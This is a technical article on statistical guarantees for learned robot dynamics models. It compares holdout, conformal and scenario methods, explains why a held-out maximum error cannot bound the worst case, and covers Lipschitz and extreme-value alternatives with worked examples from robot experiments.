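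The polynomial's value replaces the residual size, so the same mathematics applies. With confidence 1 − δ, the set contains at least a fraction δ^(1/N) of future states. Tebjou and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with 200 calibration states. By the theorem, the set should miss at most about 2% of states, with 99% confidence. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time measuring the share of 10,000 states that the set missed. The share exceeded the limit in 6 repeats, within the 10 allowed at 99% confidence.

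### What reusing the data costs

The derivation assumes the model is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out residuals. Residuals on the training transitions would not work because they are not independent draws from the distribution of future errors.

An earlier theorem by Devonport and colleagues used one set of points both to fit the polynomial and to set the threshold. Tebjou and colleagues believe that its proof neglects the dependence between the two, and they restate the theorem as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is correct, reusing the points requires many more of them. For a two-dimensional state and polynomials of order 10, it requires about 960,000 samples for 99% coverage at 95% confidence, compared with 299 when the calibration data are separate.

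Using held-out data to choose between a few finished models is a much smaller problem. Suppose an engineer trains twenty networks, computes the maximum error of each on the same 1,000 held-out transitions, and keeps the network with the smallest maximum. For any one network, the chance that future errors exceed its maximum at a rate above ε is (1 − ε)^1000. The chance that this happens for at least one of the twenty is at most 20(1 − ε)^1000. Setting this bound equal to 5% gives ε = 0.6%, double the 0.3% that the engineer could certify with a single network. The engineer has to count every candidate network, including those discarded early and never mentioned in the paper.

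### Scenario optimisation, conformal prediction and the holdout method

Papers on data-driven safety derive this guarantee in three ways, using different terms. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares the three derivations in detail. Their formulas all reduce to (1 − ε)^N for the held-out maximum.

In scenario optimisation, the problem is to find the smallest b such that b ≥ |r| for each of the N held-out residuals, and its solution is w. In the version that Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak use, the engineer may also discard k of the samples. With n decision variables, the chance that the solution fails on more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most

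(k+n−1 choose k) · Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to k + n − 1.

With one variable and no discarded samples, n = 1 and k = 0. The first factor is then 1, and the sum has one term, (1 − ε)^N.

Split conformal prediction assigns each calibration point a score, here |r|. The engineer chooses an average error rate α, and the threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. With α = 1/(N + 1), the threshold is the largest of the N scores, w. The coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta(N + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l = ⌊(N + 1)α⌋. Here l = 1, so the distribution is again Beta(N, 1).

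In the holdout method, the engineer fixes a bound b before seeing the test data and counts how many of N fresh residuals exceed it. If the true exceedance rate is e, the chance that none exceed b is (1 − e)^N. When none do, the engineer reports the largest e for which this chance is at least δ, which is e = 1 − δ^(1/N). For N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this is 0.3%.

The last method gives the same number as the other two, even though a bound fixed in advance could have failed the holdout test, while w has zero exceedances in the held-out data by construction. As the derivation at the start of the section shows, w has poor coverage exactly when all N residuals are below s*. This is also the condition for the fixed level s* to pass a zero-exceedance holdout test, and its probability is (1 − ε)^N. Setting w on half of the data and testing it on the other half therefore does not strengthen the guarantee.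 Even with no exceedances in the test half, 500 residuals give a bound no better than 0.6%.

The methods do differ when the engineer counts the exceedances first and sets the error rate afterwards. The holdout method is valid for any number of exceedances, but conformal prediction needs α to be fixed in advance, and Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak criticise a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal for deriving it from the observed count. They repair the argument by replacing δ with δ/(N + 1), so that the conformal guarantee holds for all N + 1 possible counts at once. With N = 1,000, no exceedances and δ = 5%, this raises the certified error rate from 0.30% to 0.99%.

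They measured the difference for reachable sets of the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. Over 50 trials with 1,500 samples each, the average limit was 2.26% for the holdout method and 2.80% for the repaired conformal one. With 15,000 samples, the limits were 0.73% and 0.84%. The recipe avoids this penalty because it always uses the top rank, but the penalty applies if an engineer decides to ignore the largest residual after seeing them sorted.

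Another of their experiments compares an average coverage guarantee with a high-confidence one, using 1,047 samples and a 95% coverage target. Conformal prediction, which aims for 95% coverage on average, left the 51 highest scores outside the set. Scenario optimisation, with a one-in-a-billion chance of coverage falling below 95%, discarded only 6, so its set was larger. For engineers who want a PAC guarantee, they recommend the holdout method or scenario optimisation over conformal prediction, mainly because conformal prediction needs more data to bring its coverage reliably close to the target.

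### A separate maximum for each state variable

Gupta and Hwang used one bound per state variable. If each bound is a held-out maximum, the disturbance set is a box whose half-widths w₁, …, w_d are the largest errors in each variable. Coverage is then the probability that a new residual is within the bounds for all d variables.

Choosing d numbers from the data gives more room for bad luck than choosing one. A theorem by Campi and Garatti, which Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, restate, covers this case. The chance that coverage is below 1 − ε is at most

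Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

This is the probability that an event with probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. For d = 1, it is again (1 − ε)^N.

Take a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables, namely horizontal position, height, tilt and their rates of change. For 99% coverage at 95% confidence, the sum gives N = 1,049, where a single maximum needs 299. With only 1,000 held-out transitions, the result depends on how the engineer builds the box:

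| Box around the six-dimensional residuals | Numbers taken from the held-out data | Exceedance rate certified at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions fixed in advance, one overall scale | 1 | 0.30% |
| Six half-widths | 6 | 1.05% |
| Separate upper and lower end for each variable | 12 | 1.8% |
| Six half-widths, each certified separately and the rates added | 6 | 2.9% |

The last row shows the result an engineer might get without the theorem, by giving each variable one-sixth of δ, applying the one-variable formula six times, and adding the six exceedance rates. The box is the same as in the second row, but the certified rate is nearly three times as high.

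The first row offers the best trade-off. Before looking at the held-out data, the engineer estimates a typical error for each variable from other data, such as validation errors from an earlier experiment. For each held-out residual, the engineer divides each component by its typical error and keeps the largest ratio. The largest of these ratios over all 1,000 transitions scales the whole box. If the proportions are poor, the box will be too wide in some directions, but the guarantee still holds. To certify 0.3% with six free half-widths, the engineer would need about 3,500 transitions.

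The one-variable-per-side option in the third row is useful when errors are biased in one direction. For a single variable, it is Wilks's original problem of using the smallest and largest sample values as bounds, and Chen and Zhou give the required sample sizes. Enclosing 99.9% of values with 99.9% confidence requires 9,230 samples, compared with 6,905 for an upper bound alone.

These figures are upper limits. The sum is exact when d different transitions always set the d half-widths. If one transition, such as a hard knock, produces the largest error in all six variables, it sets the entire box, and the true chance of falling short is smaller. The average version of the result is d/(N + 1), or 0.6% for six half-widths and 1,000 transitions. It has the same form as the bound m/(n + 1) that Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff derived for m adjustable sizes and n recorded runs.

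*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* has a related case. Its scaled copy of the trusted outer set can also shift, so for a six-dimensional state the method takes seven numbers from the data, one for the scale and six for the shift. It uses a simpler sufficient condition,

N ≥ (1/ε) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/δ) + d),

where e is Euler's number and d is the number of state variables. For 99% coverage at 95% confidence, this asks for 1,424 samples. Evaluating the binomial sum directly for seven numbers gives about 1,180, so the convenience costs roughly a fifth more data.

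### A wheeled robot and a quadruped

Akella and colleagues tested the one-number guarantee on hardware. They used it to measure what they call the sim2real gap, the largest difference between a real robot's next state and the next state that a simple model predicts. The model was a unicycle. Its state is a position on the floor and a heading, and its inputs are a forward speed and a turning rate. They specified the model by hand instead of learning it, but the theorem applies to any fixed model.

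One robot was a small wheeled vehicle in the Robotarium, a remotely operated test arena at Georgia Tech. The other was a four-legged robot with its own walking controller, which turned unicycle commands into leg movements. The model predicted 0.033 seconds ahead for the wheeled robot and 0.1 seconds for the four-legged robot.

They tried to make the samples independent. For each one, they picked a random position, drove the robot to within 0.1 m of it, and recorded the state. They then applied a random input and compared the outcome with the model's prediction. After the measurement they kept applying the same input, for 50 time steps in all on the wheeled robot and 1,000 on the quadruped, so that the next sample would start from a fairly arbitrary place. This is a better procedure than cutting one long recording into transitions. However, the guarantee applies to random positions and random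 inputs, and a robot under a navigation controller will encounter a different distribution of both.

The Robotarium experiment used the first 600 of 2,400 observations to set the bound. The largest error among these was 0.198. Since 0.995^600 is 0.049, this bound covers at least 99.5% of errors with 95% confidence. As a check, a plot of all 2,400 errors showed that 0.198 was above their 99.5th percentile.

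The check is valid but more lenient than it appears, because a quarter of its data were the 600 errors that set the bound, and these cannot exceed it. Up to 12 of the remaining 1,800 errors (0.67%) could have exceeded 0.198 without failing the check, whereas a test on those 1,800 alone would have allowed 9. The bound would probably have passed the stricter test too, since in theory about 3 of the 1,800 would exceed it on average.

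The quadruped experiment had 100 observations. Since 0.97^100 is 0.048, the largest held-out error bounds at least 97% of future errors with 95% confidence. There was no larger sample to compare with.

Akella and colleagues then used the bounds to test navigation controllers in simulation. At every step, the simulator added a random error, drawn uniformly from the ball whose radius is the measured gap. Each scenario had ten fixed obstacles, three moving ones and three possible goals for the wheeled robot, and five fixed obstacles and one goal for the quadruped. A controller failed if the robot hit anything.

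They applied the same order-statistic argument to the worst result in 300 simulated scenarios. If none of the 300 fails, the success rate in the simulator is at least 99% with 95% confidence. They tried at least ten sets of controllers before choosing the final ones, which weakens that confidence, because a bad controller has a 5% chance of passing each time and each additional try raises the overall chance that one passes. But they also ran the final controllers in 20,000 simulated scenarios, and the result agreed with the bound.

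The controllers then ran on the real robots without further tuning. The wheeled robot completed all 40 of its randomised runs, and the quadruped completed all 10 of its runs.

Those runs are a zero-failure holdout test, so the formula applies to them too. If 40 out of 40 runs succeed, the success rate is above 0.05^(1/40), or about 93%, with 95% confidence. For 10 out of 10, it is above 74%. One passage can be read as describing four additional runs on each robot, which would raise the quadruped's figure from 74% to 81% and leave the other almost unchanged. Showing a 99% success rate on hardware alone with the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. The method is attractive because it avoids these runs, but its 99% figure then depends on the simulator.

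The simulator's use of the bound is the weakest step. The guarantee is that most real errors lie somewhere in the ball, but they may not be spread evenly over it, and each may depend on the last. For example, a robot with one worn wheel veers the same way at every step.

For the cart with the stronger controller, the distance from the predicted path depends heavily on whether the residuals are independent. If each residual is an independent random draw between −0.05 and 0.05 m, the typical distance after 20 steps is about 0.07 m, and the largest in 300 simulated runs is about 0.2 m. If the track slopes slightly and every residual is +0.05 m, the distance is 0.44 m. No residual exceeds the bound in either case. The cart would almost certainly miss an obstacle 0.35 m from the path in all 300 random tests, but would hit it on the sloping track.

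Reachability analysis would catch this, because it lets the error take its worst value at every step, but the measured bound for the wheeled robot is too large to be practical. In 0.033 seconds the unicycle model moves the robot by at most 0.0066 m and turns it by at most 0.10 radians, so the bound of 0.198 is nearly twice the largest motion the model can predict. Much of the error may be in heading, since the norm combines radians and metres, but the ball allows all of it to be in position. Whatever the controller did, an adversary could then push the robot from the centre of the 3.2 m by 2 m arena over the nearer edge in six steps, or a fifth of a second.

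## Why the held-out maximum is not a worst-case bound

Formal verification requires a disturbance bound at least as large as the worst-case residual W, the supremum of |r| over every case that the safety claim covers, so a small exceedance rate is not enough. The held-out transitions are a finite selection of these cases, so their maximum w is at most W. If residual sizes have a continuous distribution, w is less than W with probability one.

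Reachability analysis covers starting states that simulation would miss, but when its disturbance bound comes from 1,000 recorded transitions, it covers model errors only up to the largest among those transitions.

The shortfall may be tiny, as it is for uniformly distributed errors, or W may be fourteen times w, and an engineer can't tell which from the 1,000 residuals.

### An error in one centimetre of track

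Suppose the cart's track has a damaged joint, 1 cm long and centred 0.40 m from the middle. Everywhere else the residual is at most 0.05 m. A cart that starts a step on the joint is jolted and ends the step 0.7 m further out than the model predicts. One in 10,000 recorded transitions starts on the joint.

With the stronger controller (a = 0.9) and w = 0.05, the recipe certifies runs of any length on a track that ends 1 m from the middle. From step 16 on, the reachable set includes the joint, so the certificate covers carts at the joint. For a cart there, the model predicts a next position of 0.36 m, but the true next position is 1.06 m, which is off the end of the track.

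If a region has probability p, the chance that N independent transitions all miss it is (1 − p)^N.

| Held-out transitions N | Chance of missing a region with p = 1 in 10,000 | Chance of missing a region with p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

The statistical guarantee still holds even though the safety verdict is false. With 1,000 transitions, it bounds the exceedance rate at 0.3% of future transitions with 95% confidence, and the true rate is 0.01% if the joint causes the only exceedances.

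### No finite upper limit works for every distribution

An engineer might replace the maximum with some other upper limit U on W, computed from N independent residuals. U could be 1.5w or the output of an elaborate statistical model. It must satisfy U ≥ W with probability at least 1 − δ, say 95%, whatever distribution the residuals have.

*Claim.* Any rule that meets this requirement gives U = ∞ with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution of residuals.

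*Proof.* Let F be any distribution of residual sizes, and let M be any number, however large. Let G be the distribution in which the residual size is drawn from F with probability 1 − p and equals M with probability p. The worst case under G is at least M, so the rule may give U < M with probability at most δ when the data come from G.

With probability (1 − p)^N, all N residuals from G come from its F part, and then they are distributed exactly like a sample from F. Therefore

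(1 − p)^N · P(U < M under F) ≤ P(U < M under G) ≤ δ.

This holds for every p above zero. Letting p shrink to zero gives P(U < M under F) ≤ δ. Since M was arbitrary, U is finite with probability at most δ. ∎

However well behaved F is, a valid rule at 95% confidence must return infinity at least 95% of the time, even if no residual ever exceeds 0.05 m. A rule that ignores the data and returns infinity with probability 95% and zero otherwise also meets the requirement, and no valid rule returns finite values more often. A safety factor doesn't help, because 1.5w is always finite and the confidence it can guarantee across all distributions is therefore zero.

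Recording where each residual occurred makes no difference, because the large error can occupy any region of states with probability p. Knowing a physical limit also helps little. If the cart and its predicted position are both on the 2 m track, no residual can exceed 2 m. The same proof with M = 2 then shows that a valid U must be at least 2 m with probability 1 − δ, so the data do not improve on the physical limit.

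Wasserman (2011) summarises results of this kind in *Low Assumptions, High Dimensions*. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) showed that no useful confidence set for a mean is valid for every distribution on the real line. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version in which any confidence interval for the mean with this validity has infinite expected length. This rules out a useful U, because the interval from −U to U contains the mean of a one-dimensional signed residual whenever U ≥ W. The maximum is harder to bound than the mean. If every residual is at most 2 m, a hidden region of probability p can shift the mean by no more than about 2p metres, but it can raise the maximum to 2 m.

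Donoho (1988) found in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* that, for quantities such as the number of peaks in an unknown density, one-sided confidence statements can work but two-sided ones are generally impossible without further assumptions. For example, a statistician can be 95% confident that a density has at least three peaks, but cannot set an upper limit because a further peak may be too small to show up in the sample.

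The worst-case residual W behaves the same way. Moving one part in a billion of the probability to a huge value barely changes the distribution but raises W enormously. Lowering W below some level means removing all the probability above that level, a change that a large enough sample would reveal. The data can therefore show with certainty that W is at least w, but showing that W is at most U requires information from outside the data.

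### A limit on how fast the error can change

The usual remedy is to assume smoothness. A bound on the model's error at every state is a confidence band around a curve. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* concludes from Donoho's result that useful bands usually don't exist for arbitrary curves, so one has to restrict the curve, for instance by limiting how rough it can be.

For a dynamics model, the standard restriction is a Lipschitz constant. Suppose there is no noise, so that the residual is a fixed function e(z) of the state and input together, z = (x, u). Suppose also that

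|e(z) − e(z′)| ≤ L·|z − z′|

for every pair of points in the region the claim covers, and that every point in the region lies within a distance b of some sampled point. Take any z and let zᵢ be the nearest sample. By the triangle inequality,

|e(z)| ≤ |e(zᵢ)| + |e(z) − e(zᵢ)| ≤ w + L·b.

Since z was arbitrary, **W ≤ w + L·b**.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use this bound in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* and illustrate it on a system with one state and no input, over the interval from −1 to 2. The largest error at their samples is 0.1161, the error's Lipschitz constant is 0.1919, and the largest distance from any point in the interval to its nearest sample is 0.3633. The bound is 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633 ≈ 0.186, which is 60% above the sample maximum.

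The derivation uses the model's own training points as samples. This would be a serious mistake in the statistical argument, but it is harmless here because the derivation doesn't use probability. It requires only the error at each sample, the distance to the nearest sample, and a correct L. An engineer can therefore pool training and held-out transitions to make b smaller.

Assuming L = 1 rules out the damaged joint. Even if the error rises smoothly from 0.05 m at the edge of the joint to 0.7 m at its centre, 5 mm away, L must be at least 130. For systems that make and break contact, such as a robot pushing a box, the error may jump at the moment of contact, and then no finite L is correct.

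Noise can also give two transitions from the same state and input different outcomes, which makes the apparent slope infinite. Partly for this reason, Knuth and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics. If the engineer knows that the noise never exceeds ν, the bound becomes w + L·b + 2ν. One ν covers noise that may have hidden part of the error at the sample, and the other covers noise at the new point. But ν is another worst-case value that can't be established from data alone.

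Knuth and colleagues also limit their claim to part of the state space. They discard training points with unusually large errors, draw a ball around each of the rest, and restrict the planner to the union of the balls. This keeps b small where the robot will go. The planned path must also stay far enough inside the union that a model error as large as the bound can't push the robot out of it.

A more recent variant lets the bound vary across the state space. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compare a simple model with a detailed stochastic simulator. They cover the state space with balls of radius ε, run the simulator repeatedly from each centre with each of a finite set of inputs, and fit a function that lies above the average gap at every centre. They then add a Lipschitz constant times ε to account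 for points between centres, and a further margin because each average comes from finitely many runs.

An earlier method treated the simulator as deterministic, but 44 of 1,000 runs of its TurtleBot controller from one starting state ended in collisions. This failure motivated the new bound, which accounts for randomness but limits only the gap between the model and the *average* next state. A single noisy step can land further away, and the containment proof needs a bound on every step. The probability calculation, which uses Chebyshev's inequality, also covers only one state and input at a time, whereas a reachability proof needs the bound to hold for all states and inputs simultaneously.

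### The number of samples

The Lipschitz bound needs relatively few samples for the cart because, with the controller fixed, the residual depends only on position. Twenty evenly spaced positions on the 2 m track give b = 0.05. If L = 1 and the largest error is still 0.05, the disturbance bound is 0.10, and the stronger controller's interval levels off at 1.0 m, at the ends of the track. A thousand positions give b = 0.001 and an interval of 0.51 m, hardly wider than the recipe's 0.50 m.

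The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each state variable and input is rescaled to a range of width 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, then for L = 1 and a slack L·b of 0.05 the grid needs 10 points along each axis, or 10^d points for d variables. A planar quadrotor has six states and two inputs, so it needs 10^8 points. Recording them at ten transitions a second takes 116 days, assuming someone can put the quadrotor in each of those states. If L limits the change per unit of Euclidean distance, a cubic grid has to be finer, and the count rises to about 4 × 10^11, which takes 1,300 years to record.

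Certifying one fixed controller removes the two inputs and reduces the first figure to a million points, but L must then account for how sharply the controller reacts to changes in state.

Choosing the points more cleverly does not avoid exponential growth. Dietrich and colleagues, in the paper with the 3,000 simulated quadrotor trajectories, consider what it would take to turn a probabilistic bound into a certain one by enlarging it, which they call de-randomisation. Suppose a function h is L-Lipschitz on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and is positive on at most a fraction ε of the ball's volume. For a dynamics model, h could be the residual size minus w, which is positive wherever an exceedance occurs. The enlargement needed then depends on how large h can be.

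Their construction is a cone, h(x) = s − L|x|, with its peak of height s at the centre. It is positive within a distance s/L of the centre, and that smaller ball occupies a fraction (s/L)^d of the volume. Setting this fraction equal to ε gives

s = L·ε^(1/d).

In high dimensions, a region can have very little volume and still be wide enough for a Lipschitz function to rise substantially inside it. With M samples, ε can be no smaller than roughly 1/M, so keeping the residual's excess over w below γ takes about (L/γ)^d samples. For L = 1, the table shows how large this excess can be when the residual exceeds w in only 0.3% of the ball's volume, and how many samples it takes to keep the excess below 0.05.

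| Variables d | Possible excess over w | Samples for an excess below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 400 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 64 million |
| 8 | 0.48 | 26 billion |

The base is 20 instead of 10 because a ball of radius 1 is two units wide. In eight dimensions, even under the Lipschitz assumption, the 0.3% bound from 1,000 transitions still allows a residual almost half a unit above w.

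The same (L/γ)^d is a known lower bound on the number of samples needed in zeroth-order optimisation, the problem of finding a function's maximum from its values alone. It applies to any algorithm, even one that uses earlier results to choose each point. Dietrich and colleagues conclude from this match that removing one of the two layers of probability in a data-driven guarantee, the exceedance rate or the confidence, takes about as many samples as removing both. An engineer who knows L and can collect that many samples might as well place the points on a grid and get a deterministic bound. They add that somebody who knows this much about the dynamics can often compute a conventional reachable set anyway.

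These results apply to the worst Lipschitz function, and an engineer who knows more about the error may need far fewer measurements. If the physics implies that the error is linear in the state and input plus a constant, d + 1 well-placed noise-free measurements determine it everywhere. Nine measurements would then be enough for the quadrotor, but assuming linearity is much stronger than assuming a Lipschitz constant.

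### A lower bound for recovering the reachable set itself

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. They consider a system without inputs or disturbances. An engineer starts it from N random states, observes its state at time T in each run, and estimates the reachable set from these endpoints, without a learned model.

Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of the estimated or true reachable set lies from the other set, is a stricter test of accuracy than coverage. An estimate can contain 99.9% of endpoints and still omit a long, thin spike that may reach an obstacle. High coverage implies a small Hausdorff distance only under extra conditions. Liu and colleagues require a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics, an initial set without thin parts, and a minimum sampling density throughout that set.

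Let n be the number of state variables, R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, and r the accuracy wanted. If

N < (e^(LT)·R/r)^n · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1),

then for every possible estimator there is some system on which it misses the target accuracy with probability above δ. The factor e^(LT) is the most that the dynamics can stretch a gap between two neighbouring starting states by time T. The proof resembles the hidden-region argument: two systems have clearly different reachable sets, but N endpoints seldom reveal which system produced them.

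For six states, R/r = 10, LT = 1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives a lower bound of 7.3 million endpoints. Doubling the time horizon multiplies this by e^6, or about 400, to 2.9 billion. Liu and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large sample comes within r of every part of the set. The sufficient number depends on accuracy and time horizon in the same way as the lower bound, but for LT = 1 it is about 6 × 10^13, some eight million times the lower bound.

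The result concerns endpoints rather than residuals, and it assumes independent samples. It also uses Hausdorff distance, which counts an overly large estimate as error even though a safety proof permits one. It therefore doesn't show that certifying a controller with a learned model takes millions of transitions. Liu and colleagues made better use of a given number of samples by choosing starting states adaptively for a simulated robot arm, but the task still became much harder as the dimension grew.

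### Whether a probability is the more honest claim

Defenders of probabilistic bounds can accept all of this and still prefer their own. They argue that every bound for an unknown physical system rests on an assumption, and that the one behind w + L·b is just less visible. The engineer does not know L in advance. L is itself a supremum, the steepest slope of the error anywhere, so the impossibility proof applies to it too, with a steep spot in place of a large error. Sangeerth and colleagues describe assuming Lipschitz constants as unrestrictive because they can be estimated from data, but an engineer who estimates L this way has only moved the unverifiable claim from the size of the error to its slope. The one clear exception is a system with a known formula. In *Certification of Autoencoder-based Models for Dynamical Systems*, Ledda, Deplano and colleagues (2025) use optimisation to compute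 a network's largest one-step error when the true system is piecewise linear.

A PAC guarantee assumes only that the held-out and future transitions are independent draws from the same source, and an engineer can help satisfy this assumption by randomising the experiment. Dietrich and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to object to two layers of probability, but they think removing them is rarely worthwhile where sampling is acceptable at all. An earlier method for certifying learned control policies used the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to limit how far trajectories could diverge, which was very conservative. *From Global to Local* (2026) explicitly trades that constant for a divergence bound estimated from independent samples, which holds with a stated probability and confidence.

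This reply is convincing when L comes from the same data as w. It is weaker when L comes from another source, such as a limit on motor torque or a manufacturer's range for a friction coefficient. The proof then shows exactly which physical facts would make the controller safe, and other people can check them. The assumed L is also easy to refute in a noise-free system, where a single pair of transitions with a slope above L shows that it is wrong, whereas a single exceedance of w is no evidence against a claim that allows 0.3% of them.

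Held-out data alone cannot establish the worst-case error W. The bound w + L·b holds only if L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the error, and with eight variables it is usually impractical to sample densely enough to make L·b small. Estimating L from the same transitions has the same problem as using w, because the largest value in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum.

Those who defend w as a probabilistic bound must accept that it does not bound the worst case and that the final verdict must include its probability. For the cart, "safe" should read "safe as long as no residual exceeds 0.05 m, which at 95% confidence happens in at most 0.3% of transitions". Even this qualified claim does not limit how large an exceedance can be. A residual of 0.051 m and a kick of 0.7 m count equally towards the 0.3%, though only the kick can throw the cart off the track in one step.

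## Estimating the worst-case error with extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, estimates how far the worst-case residual W lies above the held-out maximum w by adding an assumption about the shape of the tail. If the three largest of 1,000 residuals are 0.0498, 0.0499 and 0.0500 m, there seems to be a limit just above 0.05 m. If they are 0.036, 0.041 and 0.050 m, any limit is probably much higher. The theory uses this spacing to estimate the endpoint, the largest value a residual can take.

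### How far the maximum falls short

Scale the residual sizes so that W = 1, and suppose that the chance of a residual larger than r is

1 − F(r) = (1 − r)^β, for r between 0 and 1.

With β = 1 the residuals are uniform. The larger β is, the rarer residuals near the endpoint become. The largest of N independent residuals is below m with probability F(m)^N. Setting this to one half and solving gives the median shortfall,

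1 − m = (1 − 2^(−1/N))^(1/β) ≈ (0.69/N)^(1/β).

| β | Median shortfall, N = 1,000 | Median shortfall, N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

With β = 6, the largest of 1,000 residuals is typically only 70% of the worst case, and halving the shortfall takes 2^6 = 64 times as much data.

The number of state and input variables, d, largely determines β. Suppose there is no noise and the residual size has a smooth peak of height W inside the region of interest. Near the peak, the residual size falls off quadratically, so the points with a residual within s of W form an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √s and whose volume is proportional to s^(d/2). If the data cover the area around the peak evenly, the chance of sampling a point in the ellipsoid is proportional to its volume, so β = d/2.

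For the cart with a fixed controller, d = 1 and the shortfall is less than a millionth. A planar quadrotor with six states and two inputs has β = 4 and a shortfall of about 0.16. A three-dimensional quadrotor has twelve states, which give β = 6 even before inputs are counted. These figures are rough because the power law may hold only near the peak, but they show why the held-out maximum is a worse estimate of the worst-case error for larger systems.

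### The three limiting distributions

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the maximum of a large sample from almost any familiar distribution. Let M be the largest of n independent draws. Suppose that, after a suitable shift and rescaling for each n, the distribution of M converges to a limit G that is not concentrated on a single value. Then, up to location and scale, G belongs to one of three families.

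| Family | G(y) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−y)) for every y | none |
| Fréchet | exp(−y^(−α)) for y > 0 | none |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−(−y)^β) for y < 0, and 1 from there on | y = 0 |

In the Gumbel and Fréchet families, G(y) is below 1 for every finite y, so a maximum can exceed any level. Only the reverse Weibull distribution reaches 1 at a finite point. The example tail belongs to this family. The chance that the largest of n draws is below 1 − s is (1 − s^β)^n, which for large n is close to exp(−n·s^β). This is a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint 1 and the same β.

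Statisticians usually combine the families into one formula, the generalised extreme-value distribution. Zhang and Shaby (2020), in *Uniqueness and global optimality of the maximum likelihood estimator*, write it as

exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/τ]^(−1/ξ)},

with location μ, scale τ and shape ξ. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family and ξ = 0 the Gumbel. A negative ξ gives the reverse Weibull, with β = −1/ξ and endpoint μ − τ/ξ. They also prove that the gap between the sample maximum and the endpoint shrinks roughly like n^ξ, in agreement with the shortfall formula. As β grows, ξ approaches zero, so systems with many variables lie close to the boundary beyond which no endpoint exists.

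### Two ways to fit the tail

In the block-maxima method, the engineer splits the residuals into blocks, keeps the largest from each, and fits the generalised extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable. The estimate of W is then μ − τ/ξ.

The threshold method uses every residual above some level u. For a high enough u, the excesses r − u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which an excess is larger than y with probability

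(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ is negative, this probability falls to zero at y = −σ/ξ, so the estimated endpoint is **u − σ/ξ**. The example tail fits this form exactly, because its excesses are larger than y with probability (1 − y/(1 − u))^β. This gives ξ = −1/β and σ = (1 − u)/β, so the endpoint is 1. This method often makes better use of the data than block maxima, which keep only one residual from a block that has two very large ones.

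Either way, the estimate is very sensitive to ξ, and the correction is least precise when it is largest. With β = 6 and the 100 largest of 1,000 residuals kept, the threshold is about 0.32, the true shape is ξ = −0.167, and the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.083. A fit one standard error too low puts the endpoint at about 0.8, and a fit one standard error too high puts it at about 1.5. If the fit is two standard errors too high, ξ reaches zero and there is no finite endpoint.

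### From the steepest slope to an error bound

The best-known use of this theory for learned dynamics models is by Knuth and colleagues, who use it to estimate the Lipschitz constant L in their bound W ≤ w + L·b. They fit an extreme-value distribution to slopes, which estimates only L, so the bound also requires b, the largest distance to a sample. Fitting the distribution to the residual sizes instead would estimate W directly, without using the positions of the samples.

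Their procedure for the error e(z), where z is the state and input together, is as follows.

1. Draw a batch of random pairs z, z′ from the region, compute the slope |e(z) − e(z′)|/|z − z′| for each pair, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, which gives an endpoint γ and its standard error.
4. Apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. If the gap is too large to be plausible as chance, at the 5% level, report failure.
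5. Otherwise, return γ plus a multiple of its standard error. For a probability ρ = 0.975 of overestimating L, the multiple is 1.96.

The method needs three such constants. One is for the model error, and the feedback law needs the other two, which are for the terms g₀ and g₁ of the learned model g₀(x) + g₁(x)u. At every step, the controller chooses an input that, according to the model, brings the robot to the next planned state. This cancels the previous error, so the robot is never further from the plan than one step's model error. The feedback law requires at least as many inputs as states. If the three estimates use independent samples, all three constants are large enough with probability ρ³, or about 93%. This probability does not fall with the length of the run, because the same constants apply at every step.

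Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-state example, a quadrotor with six states and six inputs, and a Kuka robot arm with seven joints.

| System | Transitions for slopes | Test p-value | Endpoint γ | Margin added | Error bound | Largest tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 1 million | 0.43 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
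| Arm, no obstacles | 275 | 0.58 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
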